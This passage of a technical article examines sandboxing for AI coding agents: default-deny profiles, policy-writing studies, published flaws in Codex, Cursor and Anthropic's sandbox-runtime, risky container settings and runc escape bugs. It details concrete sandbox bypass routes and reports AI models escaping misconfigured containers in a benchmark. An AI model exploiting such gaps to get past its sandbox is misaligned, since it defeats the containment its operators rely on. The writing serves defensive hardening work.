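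Containers can also have default-allow rules. A March 2026 pull request, *feat(docker): switch seccomp profile to deny-by-default*, proposed changing a container tool's seccomp profile from allowing by default to denying by default. Docker's own filter already denies by default, but a product that replaces it has to set that default itself.

### Starting a policy with deny

A policy can start with deny just as easily. Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI all do this on a Mac, and Lisichkin confirms that it blocks the route used against Antigravity. Trail of Bits recommends this starting point for a Seatbelt profile:

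```
(version 1)
(deny default)
(allow process-exec*)
(allow process-fork)
(allow sysctl-read)
(allow file-read-metadata)
```

A program under this profile can start other programs, read some system information, and look up file metadata such as size. It can't read file contents, write files, or use the network. For files, this is as strict as an empty container. The profile's author then adds whatever the program needs.

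People who write sandbox profiles often avoid default-deny because it takes much longer to get working. Lisichkin says that a default-allow profile rarely makes an application crash, while someone writing a default-deny profile may spend a week investigating unexplained hangs caused by a macOS service they forgot to allow. Each fix also makes the profile longer.

Writing a sandbox policy is harder for a coding agent than for a single program. Trail of Bits suggests separate profiles for commands that do different jobs, such as building a website and serving it. That doesn't suit a coding agent because nobody knows beforehand which commands it will run, so Codex's default policy starts by denying everything and then allows nearly all reads.

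Stricter read rules can also lead people to weaken their own protection. Antigravity's sandbox blocked files listed in `.gitignore`, which names files that Git should leave out of a project's history. These often include passwords and installed libraries. In *Sandboxed terminal looses ability to use venv/node_modules (or anything in .gitignore)*, a user found that ordinary Python and JavaScript tools stopped working. One suggested workaround was to disable the `.gitignore` entries between commits, which would also let the agent read any passwords they covered.

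OpenAI is testing permission profiles that make it easier to start with closed reads. Ana could write one like this:

```
default_permissions = "closed"

[permissions.closed.filesystem]
":minimal" = "read"

[permissions.closed.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
"." = "write"
".git" = "read"
".codex" = "read"
".agents" = "read"
```

Here `:minimal` covers the system files that common tools need. Commands can write in the project, except in the three protected directories. They can't read Ana's cloud credentials, and they can't use the network because she hasn't enabled it. This blocks both steps in Anthropic's exercise without a container image.

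However, the new profiles don't combine with Codex's older sandbox settings. If any configuration file that Codex loads still contains `sandbox_mode`, Codex normally uses the older settings and ignores Ana's profile. Commands could then read her credentials again.

### A test of every product's defaults

Publishing one test that runs the same list of actions in every product would best settle the argument about defaults. The documentation describes the rules in different terms and at different dates, and Google's correction shows that documentation can be wrong.

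The testers would install each product on a clean machine, record its version and turn on its sandbox without changing any other setting. They would then try to:

- read a fake password in the home directory and another in the project;
- write a file outside the project and change a Git hook inside it;
- connect to an unknown server;
- contact the Docker daemon and another local service;
- start a program through an operating-system service;
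- use a device and a selection of rarely needed system calls.

For each action, testers should record whether the product allowed it, blocked it or asked the user, because asking gives much less protection than blocking when someone has tricked the user. They should also repeat the test with a component missing so that the sandbox can't start. Container results would depend on the mounts, so testers would also need to publish the exact command used to start the container.

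Codex users can already try part of this with the `codex sandbox` command, which runs a chosen program under Codex's sandbox and, on a Mac, can log each action it blocks.

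## How hand-written policies go wrong

A policy that denies everything by default protects against forgetting to forbid something. The writer still has to decide what to allow, and many of the known mistakes are in the list of permissions or in the code that generates it.

### How a default-deny profile grows

Suppose that Ana wants to run her project's tests under a strict Seatbelt profile on her Mac. She starts with the six lines that Trail of Bits recommends and adds two rules:

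```
(allow file-read*
  (subpath "/usr")
  (subpath "/System")
  (subpath "/Users/ana/project"))
(allow file-write*
  (subpath "/Users/ana/project/build"))
```

The tests can now read the system's tools and her project, and they can write only in the project's `build` directory. (A real profile would need a few more system paths.) Over the next month, three things break:

1. The test program can't read its settings, in `/Users/ana/.config/testtool/settings.toml`. Ana lets it read all of `.config`, because other tools keep their settings there too.
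2. The tests can't create temporary files, so she lets them write in `/private/tmp`, which other programs also use.
3. A new test has to download some sample data, so she allows outgoing connections.

The profile now has three more lines:

```
(allow file-read* (subpath "/Users/ana/.config"))
(allow file-write* (subpath "/private/tmp"))
(allow network-outbound)
```

Later, a colleague saves the sample data in the project, so the tests no longer need the network. Nothing reminds Ana to delete the profile's last line. Google Cloud's command-line tool keeps its login under `.config`, so a malicious package that runs during the tests can read that login and send it to any server, even though the profile still begins with `(deny default)`.

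Each of Ana's changes solved a real problem, but an unnecessary permission has no visible effect, so she has reasons to add lines but not to remove them. Chromium's method of logging every refusal doesn't correct this, because the log doesn't show which permissions go unused.

She could have made the first rule much narrower:

```
(allow file-read*
  (literal "/Users/ana/.config/testtool/settings.toml"))
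```

Unlike `subpath`, `literal` matches only one exact path. A developer could occasionally delete the network rule and rerun the tests. If the tests pass, they probably don't need the rule.

Experienced developers also build policies this way. *Playing in the Sandbox* (2025) describes a trial in which seven developers who knew seccomp each confined the same 115-line program. Each took a different approach. Some allowed more system calls each time the program failed, and some of the finished filters allowed more than the program needed. Seven people are too few to estimate an error rate, but their task was much easier than writing a policy for an agent, since they could read the whole program in a few minutes.

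### A study of 39 people writing policies

Most developers have never written a sandbox policy. In *Sandboxing Adoption in Open Source Ecosystems*, Alhindi and Hallett (2024) searched the source code of every package they could download for four open-source operating systems, looking for direct use of sandbox features such as seccomp. They found it in 406 of Debian's 59,893 packages, and 97 of those were versions of the Firefox browser. The share of packages using these features ranged from 0.14% on FreeBSD to 1.48% on OpenBSD. No package used Landlock to build a sandbox.

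The data are from 2023, before today's coding agents, and the search covered mainly C and C++ programs. Many more packages depend on a sandboxed one. Still, few people seem to have practice writing sandbox policies. Those who write them often take on the hard parts. About four in five of the Linux packages that used seccomp also checked the values passed with system calls. In Debian, 60% of the packages that used seccomp did not use the standard helper library, so their developers wrote the filters in a language that resembles assembly code.

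The best measurement of how often people get policies wrong comes from an older study, *Empowering End Users to Confine Their Own Applications* (Schreuders, McGill and Payne, 2011), in which 39 people wrote policies with three Linux tools, in random order. The tools were SELinux, AppArmor and FBAC-LSM, which Schreuders had developed. Most participants were computing students or members of a Linux or security group, and they watched a video about each tool before using it.

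With AppArmor, participants ran a program, then used a wizard to allow or deny each thing the program had done. SELinux also generated rules from the program's activity, but participants had to use the command line and edit a file to turn the policy on. With FBAC-LSM, participants specified what the program was for, such as "Web Browser" or "Game", and got ready-made rules for that purpose.

One task was to confine the Opera web browser while keeping it usable:

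| Result for Opera | SELinux | AppArmor | FBAC-LSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants with results | 31 | 38 | 39 |
| The policy was active | 7 | 25 | 35 |
| The policy was active and the browser worked | 3 | 14 | 34 |

About 10% of participants succeeded with SELinux, 37% with AppArmor and 87% with FBAC-LSM. The SELinux figure is slightly too high because it excludes seven people whose virtual machines would no longer start, apparently due to the rules they had written.

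Ten of the AppArmor participants finished with a policy that wasn't being enforced. AppArmor has a mode that records violations without blocking them, and closing the wizard could leave a profile in that mode. Schreuders and colleagues think most of them didn't realise this.

The other task is closer to running untrusted agent code. Participants had to confine a Tetris game that came from an unknown website and that the researchers had modified to act like malware. Of those who got an AppArmor policy working, 74% let the game read the file of hashed system passwords, 68% gave it unrestricted network access, and 47% let it add itself to the programs that start at login. Some people clicked "Allow" as fast as they could. Security professionals and Linux administrators were among those who noticed nothing suspicious.

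Writing a policy from a log of a program's requests works well only if the program does nothing malicious during the recording. If someone runs a malicious package to find out what it needs, the log will include the malicious requests. Approving them has a longer effect than approving a single command in Claude Code, because the permissions stay in the profile.

There are reasons to discount the figures. Schreuders and colleagues were testing their own tool, although they didn't tell the participants. Only nine people could attempt the game with SELinux, because an existing rule on the test machines blocked the others. Participants averaged less than an hour with each tool, and the tools have changed since 2011. A professional who spends a week on a profile should do better. The large gap between the tools is harder to dismiss, since the same people used all three.

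AppArmor policies were sometimes stricter than FBAC-LSM policies. Among the 23 people who got an active Opera policy from both systems, the AppArmor policies left about five sensitive resources open on average, compared with eight for FBAC-LSM. But the browser worked under only 57% of those AppArmor policies, compared with 96% of the FBAC-LSM ones. People tend to switch off a sandbox that stops their programs from working.

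### Errors that experienced authors missed

Expertise helps, but experts can still make subtle errors. *Traps and Pitfalls* (Garfinkel, 2003) describes problems that came up in building Janus, an early sandbox that intercepted a program's system calls and checked them against a policy.

One Janus policy allowed a web server to accept one type of connection but not another. To enforce it, Janus recorded the type of each network socket when the program created it. The developers had overlooked a system call that can make an existing socket number refer to a different socket, so the record could be wrong, and Janus could approve something the policy forbade. Experienced Unix programmers wrote this code and several other people read it, but nobody noticed the error until a rewrite years later. The fix was to get the type from the kernel when making the decision.

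Garfinkel sorts such errors into five groups:

- **Copying the kernel's work.** The socket record is one example. Another is working out which file a path refers to, since the answer can differ from one process to the next.
- **Overlooking indirect routes.** A program that may not open any file can still create one by crashing, if the system saves the contents of its memory to disk.
- **Race conditions.** The program changes something after the sandbox has checked it and before the kernel uses it.
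- **Blocking only part of a complicated feature.** Garfinkel works through three successive rules to make symbolic links (files that point to other files) safe. Each rule misses a case.
- **Side effects of a refusal.** Some programs start with administrator rights and then give them up. If a sandbox refuses that request and the program doesn't check the reply, it carries on with full rights.

A stricter rule can make a program less safe. If a policy blocks a program's request to give up rights, and the program doesn't check whether the request succeeded, it can keep running with rights it was meant to drop. Garfinkel found several common system programs that didn't check. The advice is to let programs give up rights, or to stop a program completely if the policy forbids the request.

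Seatbelt and Landlock avoid the first group and most races because the kernel makes the decision using its own current information. Sandlock's supervisor works outside the kernel, so it has to guard against both. *Clair Obscur* (Gómez Moreno, Moutafis and Dionysiou) found that some recent interception tools still can't reliably catch every system call. Indirect routes and side effects can affect any kind of policy.

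Apple has made mistakes in its own sandbox language. Deshotels, Deaconescu and colleagues (2016), in *SandScout*, examined the Seatbelt profile that confined all third-party apps on iPhones. The profile denied access by default, but it had to suit every kind of app, which made it the largest and most complex of the 117 profiles in iOS 9.0.2. The researchers decompiled it, translated its rules into 1,520 logical statements, and searched these for permissions that an app shouldn't have. Three searches found 69 matches, 21 of which led to a working attack.

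These fell into seven classes. For example, any app could read the places a user had searched for in Apple Maps, and could fill the phone's storage with data that remained after the user uninstalled the app. Apps could also read the metadata of every directory, which showed when the user had last made an audio recording or played a game. The starting profile from Trail of Bits also allows programs to read metadata, so even a program that can't read any file contents may learn something about Ana.

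One rule allowed writing to paths that matched this pattern:

```
^/EmojiPreferences[.]plist
```

The `^` marks the start of the path. A `$` would mark the end, but the pattern has none, so it also matches longer names such as `EmojiPreferences.plist.sfjk32a`. iOS needed the looser match because it creates a file with a random ending and then renames it. But the rule gave every app the same access, so an app could damage the system's file.

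A fix can also be incomplete. An app with access to a user's contacts could make a second link to the contacts database and use it to keep that access after the user withdrew it. Apple added a rule against new links to anything in the contacts directory. But the rule identified the directory by its path, and apps still had permission to move the directory, so they could get around the rule. The update also left existing links in place. Apple then planned to remove apps' direct access to the database.

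Deshotels and colleagues studied only the file rules in one profile, and they had no comparable profile from another company. But they show that a default-deny policy can contain serious errors even when the sandbox's own maker wrote it and it protects a huge number of people.

### Types of mistake in coding agents

Published flaws in Codex, Anthropic's sandbox-runtime and Cursor show three different ways in which a policy can fail to express what its author meant:

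| Product | Intended rule | What the product enforced | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Commands may write only in the workspace that the user chose. | Commands could write in a directory that the model chose. | Version 0.39.0 bases the writable area on the folder where the user started the session. |
| sandbox-runtime | If the list of allowed domains is empty, commands have no network access. | If the list was empty, the network restriction was off. | Version 0.0.16 enforces the restriction. |
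| Cursor | Commands may not change a repository's Git settings. | Commands could not write to a file whose path ended in `/.git/config`. | Cursor patched the flaw in version 3.0.0. |

A flaw in Codex let the model influence where its own commands could write. The model can give a working directory for each command, and Codex could treat that directory as the part of the disk where the command was allowed to write. The operating system enforced the policy correctly, but the policy contained the wrong path. NVD's *CVE-2025-59532 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, lists versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0 as affected. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59532* (2025) adds that the block on network access still worked. The fixed version works out the directory's real location before checking it, so that a symbolic link or a `..` in the path can't disguise it. OSV's *CVE-2025-59532* (2025),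 an entry in another public database, rates the flaw 8.6 out of 10.

A deny-by-default policy would not have prevented this. In a safer design, every value that defines a boundary comes from the user or the product, and the model's values are used only for choices inside that boundary.

The sandbox-runtime flaw came from the way the code treated an empty list. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) says that the tool did not properly enforce its network sandbox when a policy had no allowed domains. An account reposted by CIRCL, a computer security centre in Luxembourg, gives the condition in the code:

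```
allowedDomains.length > 0
```

The tool turned on its network filter only if the list of allowed domains had at least one entry. An empty list should have been the strictest setting, but it let commands connect to any server, and no error message revealed the problem.

*CVE-2025-66479* (2025), from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, rates this flaw 1.8 out of 10. That seems too low for Claude Code, whose sandbox relies on the network rule to protect the files that commands can read. According to the account on CIRCL, Claude Code received the fix on 26 November 2025 without its own security notice, so users had no particular reason to check whether their data had already leaked.

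Cursor's rule identified Git's settings by their usual location. The Seatbelt profile contained this line:

```
(deny file-write* (regex "^.*/\.git/config$"))
```

The pattern has a start and an end, and it correctly matches the file it describes. But Git can keep a repository's data in a directory with another name, which the rule didn't cover. Git's settings matter because they can name programs for Git to run, and Cursor runs Git outside the sandbox. Cohen (2026), in *Git directories do not have to be called .git*, recommends finding the directory Git actually uses and protecting its settings and hooks. Cohen also recommends that Cursor not run programs named by a repository that an agent has just created.

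Cursor's profile failed in much the same way as Antigravity's default-allow profile because it allows writes by default inside the workspace, although the rest of it denies by default. An agent has to write in the workspace, so a rule allows writing there and further rules block writes to dangerous files one by one. The policies of Codex and Claude Code also allow writes there by default.

Rules about commands can fail in the same way as rules about paths. Codex had a list of commands it treated as safe, including `git show`, which normally displays part of a project's history. Codex checked only the command's name and ignored its options, some of which can do more than display things. Cohen and colleagues report that OpenAI fixed this in version 0.95.0 and paid a reward for a high-severity flaw.

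Sometimes a rule is correct but the product doesn't apply it. Cursor users can list files in `.cursorignore` to keep the agent from reading them. The forum post *cursorignore sandbox exclusions may fail with very large ignored file trees* describes a test workspace with 585,776 files. Cursor blocked one file when the list named it alone, but allowed access again after the user added a broad pattern that should also have covered it. Another post, *cursorignore sandbox behavior seems to depend on workspace being a Git repository*, describes a workspace without Git in which the list seemed to have no effect on the sandbox. Both reports are unconfirmed, and the second may describe intended behaviour. As with an AppArmor profile in recording mode, Ana would have a rule but the agent could still read the file. She can find out only by trying to read the file from inside the sandbox.

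### Whether shared generators solve the problem

Few users of Codex or Claude Code write Seatbelt rules. Each product generates them from a few settings, and supporters of sandbox policies argue that a shared, well-tested generator prevents most of the mistakes that individuals make.

The usability study supports this: more than twice as many people succeeded with FBAC-LSM, a kind of generator, as with AppArmor. OpenBSD's sandbox is similar in that a developer names broad groups of actions and the system supplies the details. One group, `stdio`, covers 69 system calls that almost every program needs. Alhindi and Hallett found that this simpler system sometimes produced a stricter sandbox than seccomp did for the same program. They also found that some developers used seccomp as though it had such groups, without using its finer controls.

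As with Docker's shared rules, one correction to a generator reaches everyone who updates.

A generator removes some errors, but the ones it introduces reach everyone who uses it. FBAC-LSM's "Web Browser" rules mistakenly gave access to Firefox's settings, so every policy built on them for Opera allowed that as well. The Codex and sandbox-runtime flaws were also errors in generators. A fixed profile that Ana typed by hand could not have had either flaw, because no code would have filled in a directory supplied by the model or decided what an empty list meant.

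Testing could catch many of the new flaws. For sandbox-runtime, a test would only have to set an empty list and try to connect to a server. For Codex, a test could set a working directory outside the project and try to write there. Cursor's flaw is harder to test for, because a developer who overlooks Git's less common arrangements when writing the rule will probably overlook them when writing the test, so someone who knows Git well would have to help.

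Users can also loosen a generated policy over time by adding writable directories and approved domains, much as Ana loosened her profile. But the generator keeps these additions short and separate from the low-level rules, so there is less to get wrong.

For most people, a maintained tool that generates sandbox profiles still seems clearly better than writing their own. OpenAI and Anthropic have engineers working on their sandboxes, and outsiders test them. Someone who writes their own profile would have to find the same problems alone.

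Supporters also point out that published flaws partly reflect scrutiny. This makes them a poor measure of how often policies are wrong, and a product with five published flaws may be safer than one that no researcher has examined. Codex's code is public, and Pillar's researchers spent several months looking for escapes in four products, but nobody publishes a security notice about a bad profile that one developer wrote for one laptop.

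Scrutiny can also miss flaws, as it did for years with the error in Janus, and a company may fix a flaw without announcing it. A product may therefore be better or worse than its number of published flaws suggests. The published flaws do show that professional teams make elementary mistakes in these policies, and that some of those mistakes last for many releases.

### An experiment to compare the tools

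The evidence supports the claim that many ordinary users fail when they have to write detailed SELinux or AppArmor rules. It doesn't give an error rate for people who write policies for coding agents. It also doesn't show that they would make fewer mistakes with containers, because Schreuders and colleagues didn't test any.

A new version of their experiment could settle this. Each participant would confine the same agent on the same project, once with Docker, once with a Seatbelt or bubblewrap policy written from scratch, and once with the settings of a product such as Codex or sandbox-runtime. The order would be random, and the researchers should have no stake in any of the tools. Each setup would have to let the agent edit the code, run the tests and download packages from one site, but prevent it from reading a fake password in the home directory, changing the project's Git hooks or contacting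 any other server.

The researchers would then replace the agent with a program that attempts every forbidden action, as Schreuders and colleagues did. They would count the attempts that succeed and check that the permitted work still runs. Without the second check, a sandbox that blocks everything would get a perfect score. The participants should include both specialists and ordinary developers, because a tool that works well for one group may work poorly for the other. Some could have a coding agent write the configuration, as many developers would now do.

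The participants should return for several sessions, because a single session wouldn't show the gradual build-up of permissions that weakened Ana's profile. They would deal with a new requirement, such as a test that needs a database, and later learn that the project has dropped it. The researchers could then count how many people remove the permission they added, and check whether that number differs between a mount in a Docker command, a line in a profile and an entry in a product's settings.

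## How containers go wrong

Like Ana's strict profile, a container can become unsafe when someone loosens it to get a job done. One added option can be enough.

Someone may choose settings that remove a container's protection, and the software then does exactly what they asked. Or the settings may be sound, but the container runtime makes a mistake while it sets the container up. Users can avoid dangerous settings themselves, but they depend on the runtime's developers to find and fix its flaws. (Kernel flaws can defeat a container too, but they also threaten OS sandbox policies.)

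### Settings that remove the protection

Suppose that Ana's agent has to build images inside its container, and the build stops with a permission error. A forum post tells her to add `--privileged`:

```
docker run --rm -it --privileged \
  -v /home/ana/project:/workspace \
  agent-image bash
```

The build now works, and the container looks the same from inside, with the image's files and its own process list. But root in the container now has every capability and can use the host's devices, including its disks. A program running as root can therefore read Ana's SSH keys from the disk without a bind mount. Docker also leaves out the seccomp filter and the AppArmor profile. *Security Misconfigurations in Open Source Kubernetes Manifests*, by Rahman and colleagues, cites an expert who called this setting "the most dangerous flag in the history of computing".

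Other settings expose less of the host. The table shows how they are written in Docker and in Kubernetes, which runs containers across many servers and takes its settings from files called manifests.

| Setting | Docker | Kubernetes | What code in the container gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged mode | `--privileged` | `privileged: true` | Every capability, the host's devices and nearly every system call |
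| Added capability | `--cap-add SYS_ADMIN` | `add: ["SYS_ADMIN"]` | A broad group of administrator's powers |
| Shared process view | `--pid=host` | `hostPID: true` | A view of every process on the host |
| Shared network | `--network host` | `hostNetwork: true` | The host's own network connections and local services |
| Broad bind mount | `-v /home/ana:/home/ana` | `hostPath` | Everything in the directory |

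Capabilities differ widely in how much power they grant. `SYS_MODULE` lets a process load code into the kernel, which effectively gives it control of the host. `SYS_ADMIN` covers many unrelated powers, including attaching file systems. Adding a capability can also loosen the seccomp filter, because Docker allows some system calls only in containers that hold a particular capability. In *A Measurement Study on Linux Container Security*, Lin, Lei and colleagues give the example of `bpf`, which loads small programs into the kernel. Adding `SYS_ADMIN` makes `bpf` available, even though Ana's command doesn't refer to system calls.

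When people let a container see the host's processes, it is usually so that a monitoring or debugging tool can work. Code in the container can then list every program running on the host, along with the command that started it, which sometimes includes a password. If the code is also allowed to trace other processes, it may be able to take over a program outside the container.

A broad bind mount can be dangerous, though it often looks harmless. Ana might mount her home directory so that the agent can find her shell settings and downloaded packages. This also exposes her keys and passwords, even if the mount is read-only. If it is writable, a command can change her shell's startup file, which will run outside the container the next time she opens a terminal. Mounting the Docker socket is even more dangerous than mounting a home directory.

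Sometimes a tool adds the mount. *runc container breakouts via procfs writes* (Sarai, 2025) mentions a developer tool that mounted the host's whole device directory, `/dev`. The mount apparently worked until a runc security update caused permission errors in rootless containers.

### How common these settings are

Rahman and colleagues downloaded 2,039 Kubernetes manifests from 92 public code repositories in November 2021 and searched them with an automatic checker:

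| Setting | Occurrences |
|---|---|
| `SYS_ADMIN` or `SYS_MODULE` capability | 20 |
| Shared network | 14 |
| Privileged mode | 10 |
| Shared process view | 5 |
| Docker socket mounted | 4 |

Privileged mode appeared in about 0.5% of the manifests. Other mistakes were far more common, including 219 usernames, passwords and tokens written directly into the files.

These counts probably understate the problem. Many manifests don't start a container, so the share among those that do must be higher. The checker searched for the name `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`, but a manifest can also use the shorter `SYS_ADMIN`, as an example in *KubeCap* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does. That may be why the checker found no dangerous capabilities in any of the 71 GitHub repositories. The only host mount it counted was the Docker socket, so the figures don't cover broad bind mounts. However, nine of the ten privileged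 containers came from 21 GitLab repositories, and a few projects may account for most of them.

Failing to tighten the defaults is much more common than removing them. Liu and colleagues examined 150 open-source Kubernetes projects that run containers. Of these, 112 (75%) didn't mention capabilities, and only 29 (19%) dropped them all. Kubernetes has no default set of its own, so containers in the 112 projects keep whatever capabilities the runtime grants. They also built a tool that works out from a program's source code which capabilities it needs. On ten projects, the tool removed 55% of the capabilities on average. The sample is small, but the result suggests many containers have capabilities their programs never use.

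In *Inside Job*, Bufalino, Martin-Navarro and colleagues (2025) looked for network misconfigurations that help an attacker who controls one container reach others. They found 634 in 287 open-source Kubernetes applications from six organisations. More than thirty of the applications have since adopted fixes the researchers proposed.

*Understanding the Security Risks of Docker Hub* covers 2,227,244 images from Docker's main public collection and warns that some commands for running them include options that can expose the host's files to the container. An agent that copies such a command from an image's documentation would create the same risk.

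Most of these figures come from server software that teams chose to publish. A developer's own `docker run` command for an agent usually stays on the laptop, so researchers can't count it. The figures also can't be compared with the SELinux and AppArmor failure rates from Schreuders and colleagues, who watched people attempt a task, because nobody knows how many people tried to write a safe manifest and failed.

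### The 2018 test of default containers

In 2018, Lin and colleagues measured how well Docker's default settings protected against real exploits. They collected 223 public exploits and picked 88 that worked on ordinary Linux. When they ran those 88 against containers with the default settings, 50 still worked.

That figure overstates how badly containers confined untrusted code. Most of the 50 exploits attacked a program inside the container, such as a faulty web application, and containers aren't designed to repair the programs they hold. The exploits that gain administrator's rights are a better guide to the danger for the host, and only 4 of those 37 worked.

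When the researchers also allowed for the `NET_ADMIN` capability, the number rose from 4 to 11. Anthropic's reference dev container adds this capability for its firewall, although its agent runs as an ordinary user.

Capabilities, seccomp, and AppArmor or SELinux together blocked 32 of the 37 exploits. Namespaces and control groups blocked 8, some of which the other protections also stopped. The separate view of the machine that namespaces provide keeps an agent from opening Ana's files, but it was much less useful against exploits that try to become root. Privileged mode keeps most of that view but removes the protections that blocked most of these exploits.

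Some of Docker's protections overlapped. One exploit had to mount a file system, which Docker forbids through both seccomp and AppArmor, and it worked only when the researchers allowed mounting in both. Other protections depended on each other. Docker stopped some exploits of the Dirty COW flaw by hiding the host's password file and limiting root's capabilities, and relaxing either protection could let an exploit succeed.

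At least one of the four successful exploits used packet sockets, which let a program build and send its own network packets. According to Liu and colleagues, creating a packet socket requires the `NET_RAW` capability, which Docker grants by default. The `--cap-drop ALL` option in Ana's hardened command should therefore have stopped that exploit.

The figure of 4 in 37 doesn't describe today's risk. The exploits dated from 2016 and 2017, and kernel developers have long since fixed the flaws they used. Docker has also tightened its seccomp filter, for example by blocking `io_uring`. But by default it still gives containers the same number of capabilities, leaves user namespaces off, and sets no limit on memory or processor time. Setting such limits stopped five more of the exploits tested in 2018, which tried to crash or overload programs. Code in a default container could also reach the Copy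 Fail flaw in 2026.

AI agents can now do much of the work that once required a skilled attacker. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) reports that models exploited known weaknesses placed in containers for its SandboxEscapeBench test, and that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at least once on every task. *AI agents escape significantly less once you close the door* (Help Net Security, 2026), a sponsored article by a researcher at the security company Escape, reports that models got out of misconfigured containers but not hardened ones. If someone leaves `--privileged` in a script, an agent may notice and use it to escape.

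### Three runc flaws in November 2025

A container with good settings still depends on the runtime to apply them. On 5 November 2025, Sarai, who helps maintain the runtime runc, announced three flaws in it that could each let code escape the container completely.

All three involved `/proc`, a directory through which the kernel provides information and accepts some settings. A few files there control the whole host, so runc restricts access to them while it sets up a container. It made these mistakes during that setup:

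| Flaw | What runc was trying to do | What it failed to check |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-31133, the masking flaw | Hide sensitive `/proc` files by mounting the empty device `/dev/null` over them | Whether the container's `/dev/null` was really the empty device |
| CVE-2025-52565, the console flaw | Connect the container's console to a terminal | Whether the terminal's path still led to a terminal |
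| CVE-2025-52881, the redirected-write flaw | Write security labels and kernel settings to particular files in `/proc` | Whether each path led to the intended file |

In each case, runc trusted a path that an attacker could change. The masking and console flaws could give the container write access to a protected kernel file. The redirected-write flaw could make runc write to the wrong file with its own privileges.

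The masking code had another error. If `/dev/null` was missing, runc ignored the problem and left the sensitive files uncovered, which could reveal information about the host. Anthropic's sandbox-runtime failed in a similar way when an empty list of domains turned off its network filter.

The redirected-write flaw came from an incomplete fix for a flaw reported in 2019. The earlier flaw could make runc write a container's AppArmor or SELinux label to an unrelated file, so the container started without that protection. The developers added a check that the file belonged to `/proc`, but didn't check that it was the right file. They knew about this gap, had discussed it at conferences, and were working on a fuller fix when other researchers reported it.

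The masking and redirected-write flaws affected every known version of runc, and the console flaw had been present since a test release of version 1.0. But an attacker could exploit them only by influencing how a container started, through custom mounts. Sarai says people who didn't run untrusted images were not exposed.

Building an image could be enough, because a Dockerfile, the file that describes how to build one, can also specify mounts. Services that built images from strangers' Dockerfiles were therefore at risk, as were developers whose agents downloaded an unfamiliar project and built its image. A script in a container that Ana had started from her own image, with fixed options, would have had far fewer means of attack.

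The danger was greater on shared servers. CNCF's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities a technical overview* (2025), from the foundation that oversees Kubernetes, warns that an escaped program could take control of every other container on the same server and possibly the whole cluster. Sarai rated each flaw 7.3 out of 10 for runc alone, and expected higher ratings for systems such as Docker and Kubernetes.

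The fixes took more than 20 patches and came out in runc versions 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3. The developers also checked every other place where runc writes to a file and found no more dangerous cases. Switching to another runtime wasn't a reliable solution, because two alternatives, crun and youki, seemed to have similar flaws. The developers of LXC, an older container system, regard any container without a user namespace as insecure, so they don't treat escapes from such containers as security flaws.

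### What user namespaces and rootless mode prevented

The protection that users had against the three flaws depended on their settings:

| Protection | Masking flaw | Console flaw | Redirected-write flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| User namespace without the host's root | Prevents the escape | Prevents the escape | Not enough by itself |
| Ordinary user in the container, with no way to gain rights | Prevents the escape | Prevents the escape | Not enough by itself |
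| Rootless mode | Prevents the escape | Prevents the escape | Blocks most of the harmful writes |
| Docker's AppArmor profile | Blocks it, unless the attacker also uses the redirected-write flaw | No help | No help against the full attack |
| Default SELinux policy | No help | Should block it, unless the attacker also uses the redirected-write flaw | No help against the full attack |

The sensitive files in `/proc` belong to the host's root, so the kernel does not let the remapped root of a user namespace write to them. Ana's hardened command also protects against the masking and console flaws, because it runs the script as an ordinary user and prevents it from gaining privileges.

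With the redirected-write flaw, runc itself writes to the wrong file. Under ordinary Docker, runc has root's rights on the host even if the container has a user namespace. Rootless mode removes those rights from runc too. According to OSV's *GHSA-cgrx-mc8f-2prm*, the flaw is especially useful to an attacker when combined with the masking flaw, because it can disable AppArmor, one of the few defences most users had against masking.

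User namespaces also worked well against older flaws. In *Towards Improving Container Security by Preventing Runtime Escapes*, Reeves, Tian and colleagues studied 59 flaws in 11 container runtimes, published from 2016 to March 2021. They found nine public escape exploits, seven of which user namespaces stopped. In all nine, some part of the host had become accessible inside the container.

User namespaces don't remove every risk. OSV's *GHSA-qw9x-cqr3-wc7r* explains that a program with root's rights could mistakenly mount a host directory that an ordinary user couldn't normally reach. The container might then read files there if the files' own permissions allowed it. Even so, runc's developers strongly recommend user namespaces to everyone.

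Given this record, Docker's decision to leave user namespaces off by default looks hard to justify on security grounds. The usual objection is that user namespaces expose kernel bugs. That risk is smaller with Docker's intermediate setting, where the daemon runs as root but remaps container users, because ordinary programs don't need permission to create namespaces. This setting would have prevented escapes through the masking and console flaws, but not through the redirected-write flaw.

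### A smaller runc flaw in 2026

*CVE-2026-41579* (Sarai, June 2026) describes another flaw in how runc handles paths. While setting up a container's `/dev` directory, runc could follow a link in a malicious image and make changes on the host instead. It could delete a file named `ptmx` or create links in an existing directory.

The flaw scored only 3.3 out of 10 because an attacker couldn't choose the links' names or targets, which made an escape unlikely. The fixed version of runc opens the directory once and keeps using it, so a link can't redirect later steps.

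Docker users were not exposed because Docker places a read-only layer over the image, which hides a malicious link before runc can follow it. Podman and containerd, a service that many Kubernetes systems use to manage containers, had no such layer. People who chose Podman for its rootless mode were better protected against the 2025 flaws but were exposed to this one.

A user namespace normally limited the damage to directories that any user could write to, but this didn't hold if the container's root was mapped to a real user on the host. In Ana's rootless setup, root in the container is mapped to her account, so runc could have made these changes in her directories.

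A fix from runc's developers also has to reach the user's machine. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-41579* (2026), last updated on 1 July, still marked runc as needing evaluation in every supported release. The delay matters little for such a minor flaw, but people who install runc from their Linux distribution depend on the same process to get fixes for serious flaws.

### Container errors and policy errors compared

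A bad container setting is often easier to recognise than a bad rule in a policy. Anyone can search a file for `privileged`, but someone checking Cursor's rule for `.git/config` had to know that Git can keep its settings elsewhere. Software can also check container settings. Podala Narasimha recommends Kubernetes' "restricted" security standard, which rejects privileged containers, shared host views and `hostPath` mounts. Plain Docker allows privileged containers.

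A single container setting can do more damage than a single flaw in a policy-based sandbox. Privileged mode removes several protections at once, whereas Codex's network block still worked when Codex let commands write outside the workspace. An option that turns off a policy-based sandbox entirely is just as bad, though the name of Claude Code's `dangerouslyDisableSandbox` warns people.

Broad bind mounts are an exception, because they are as hard to spot as a loose rule in a policy:

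```
-v /home/ana/project:/workspace
-v /home/ana:/workspace
```

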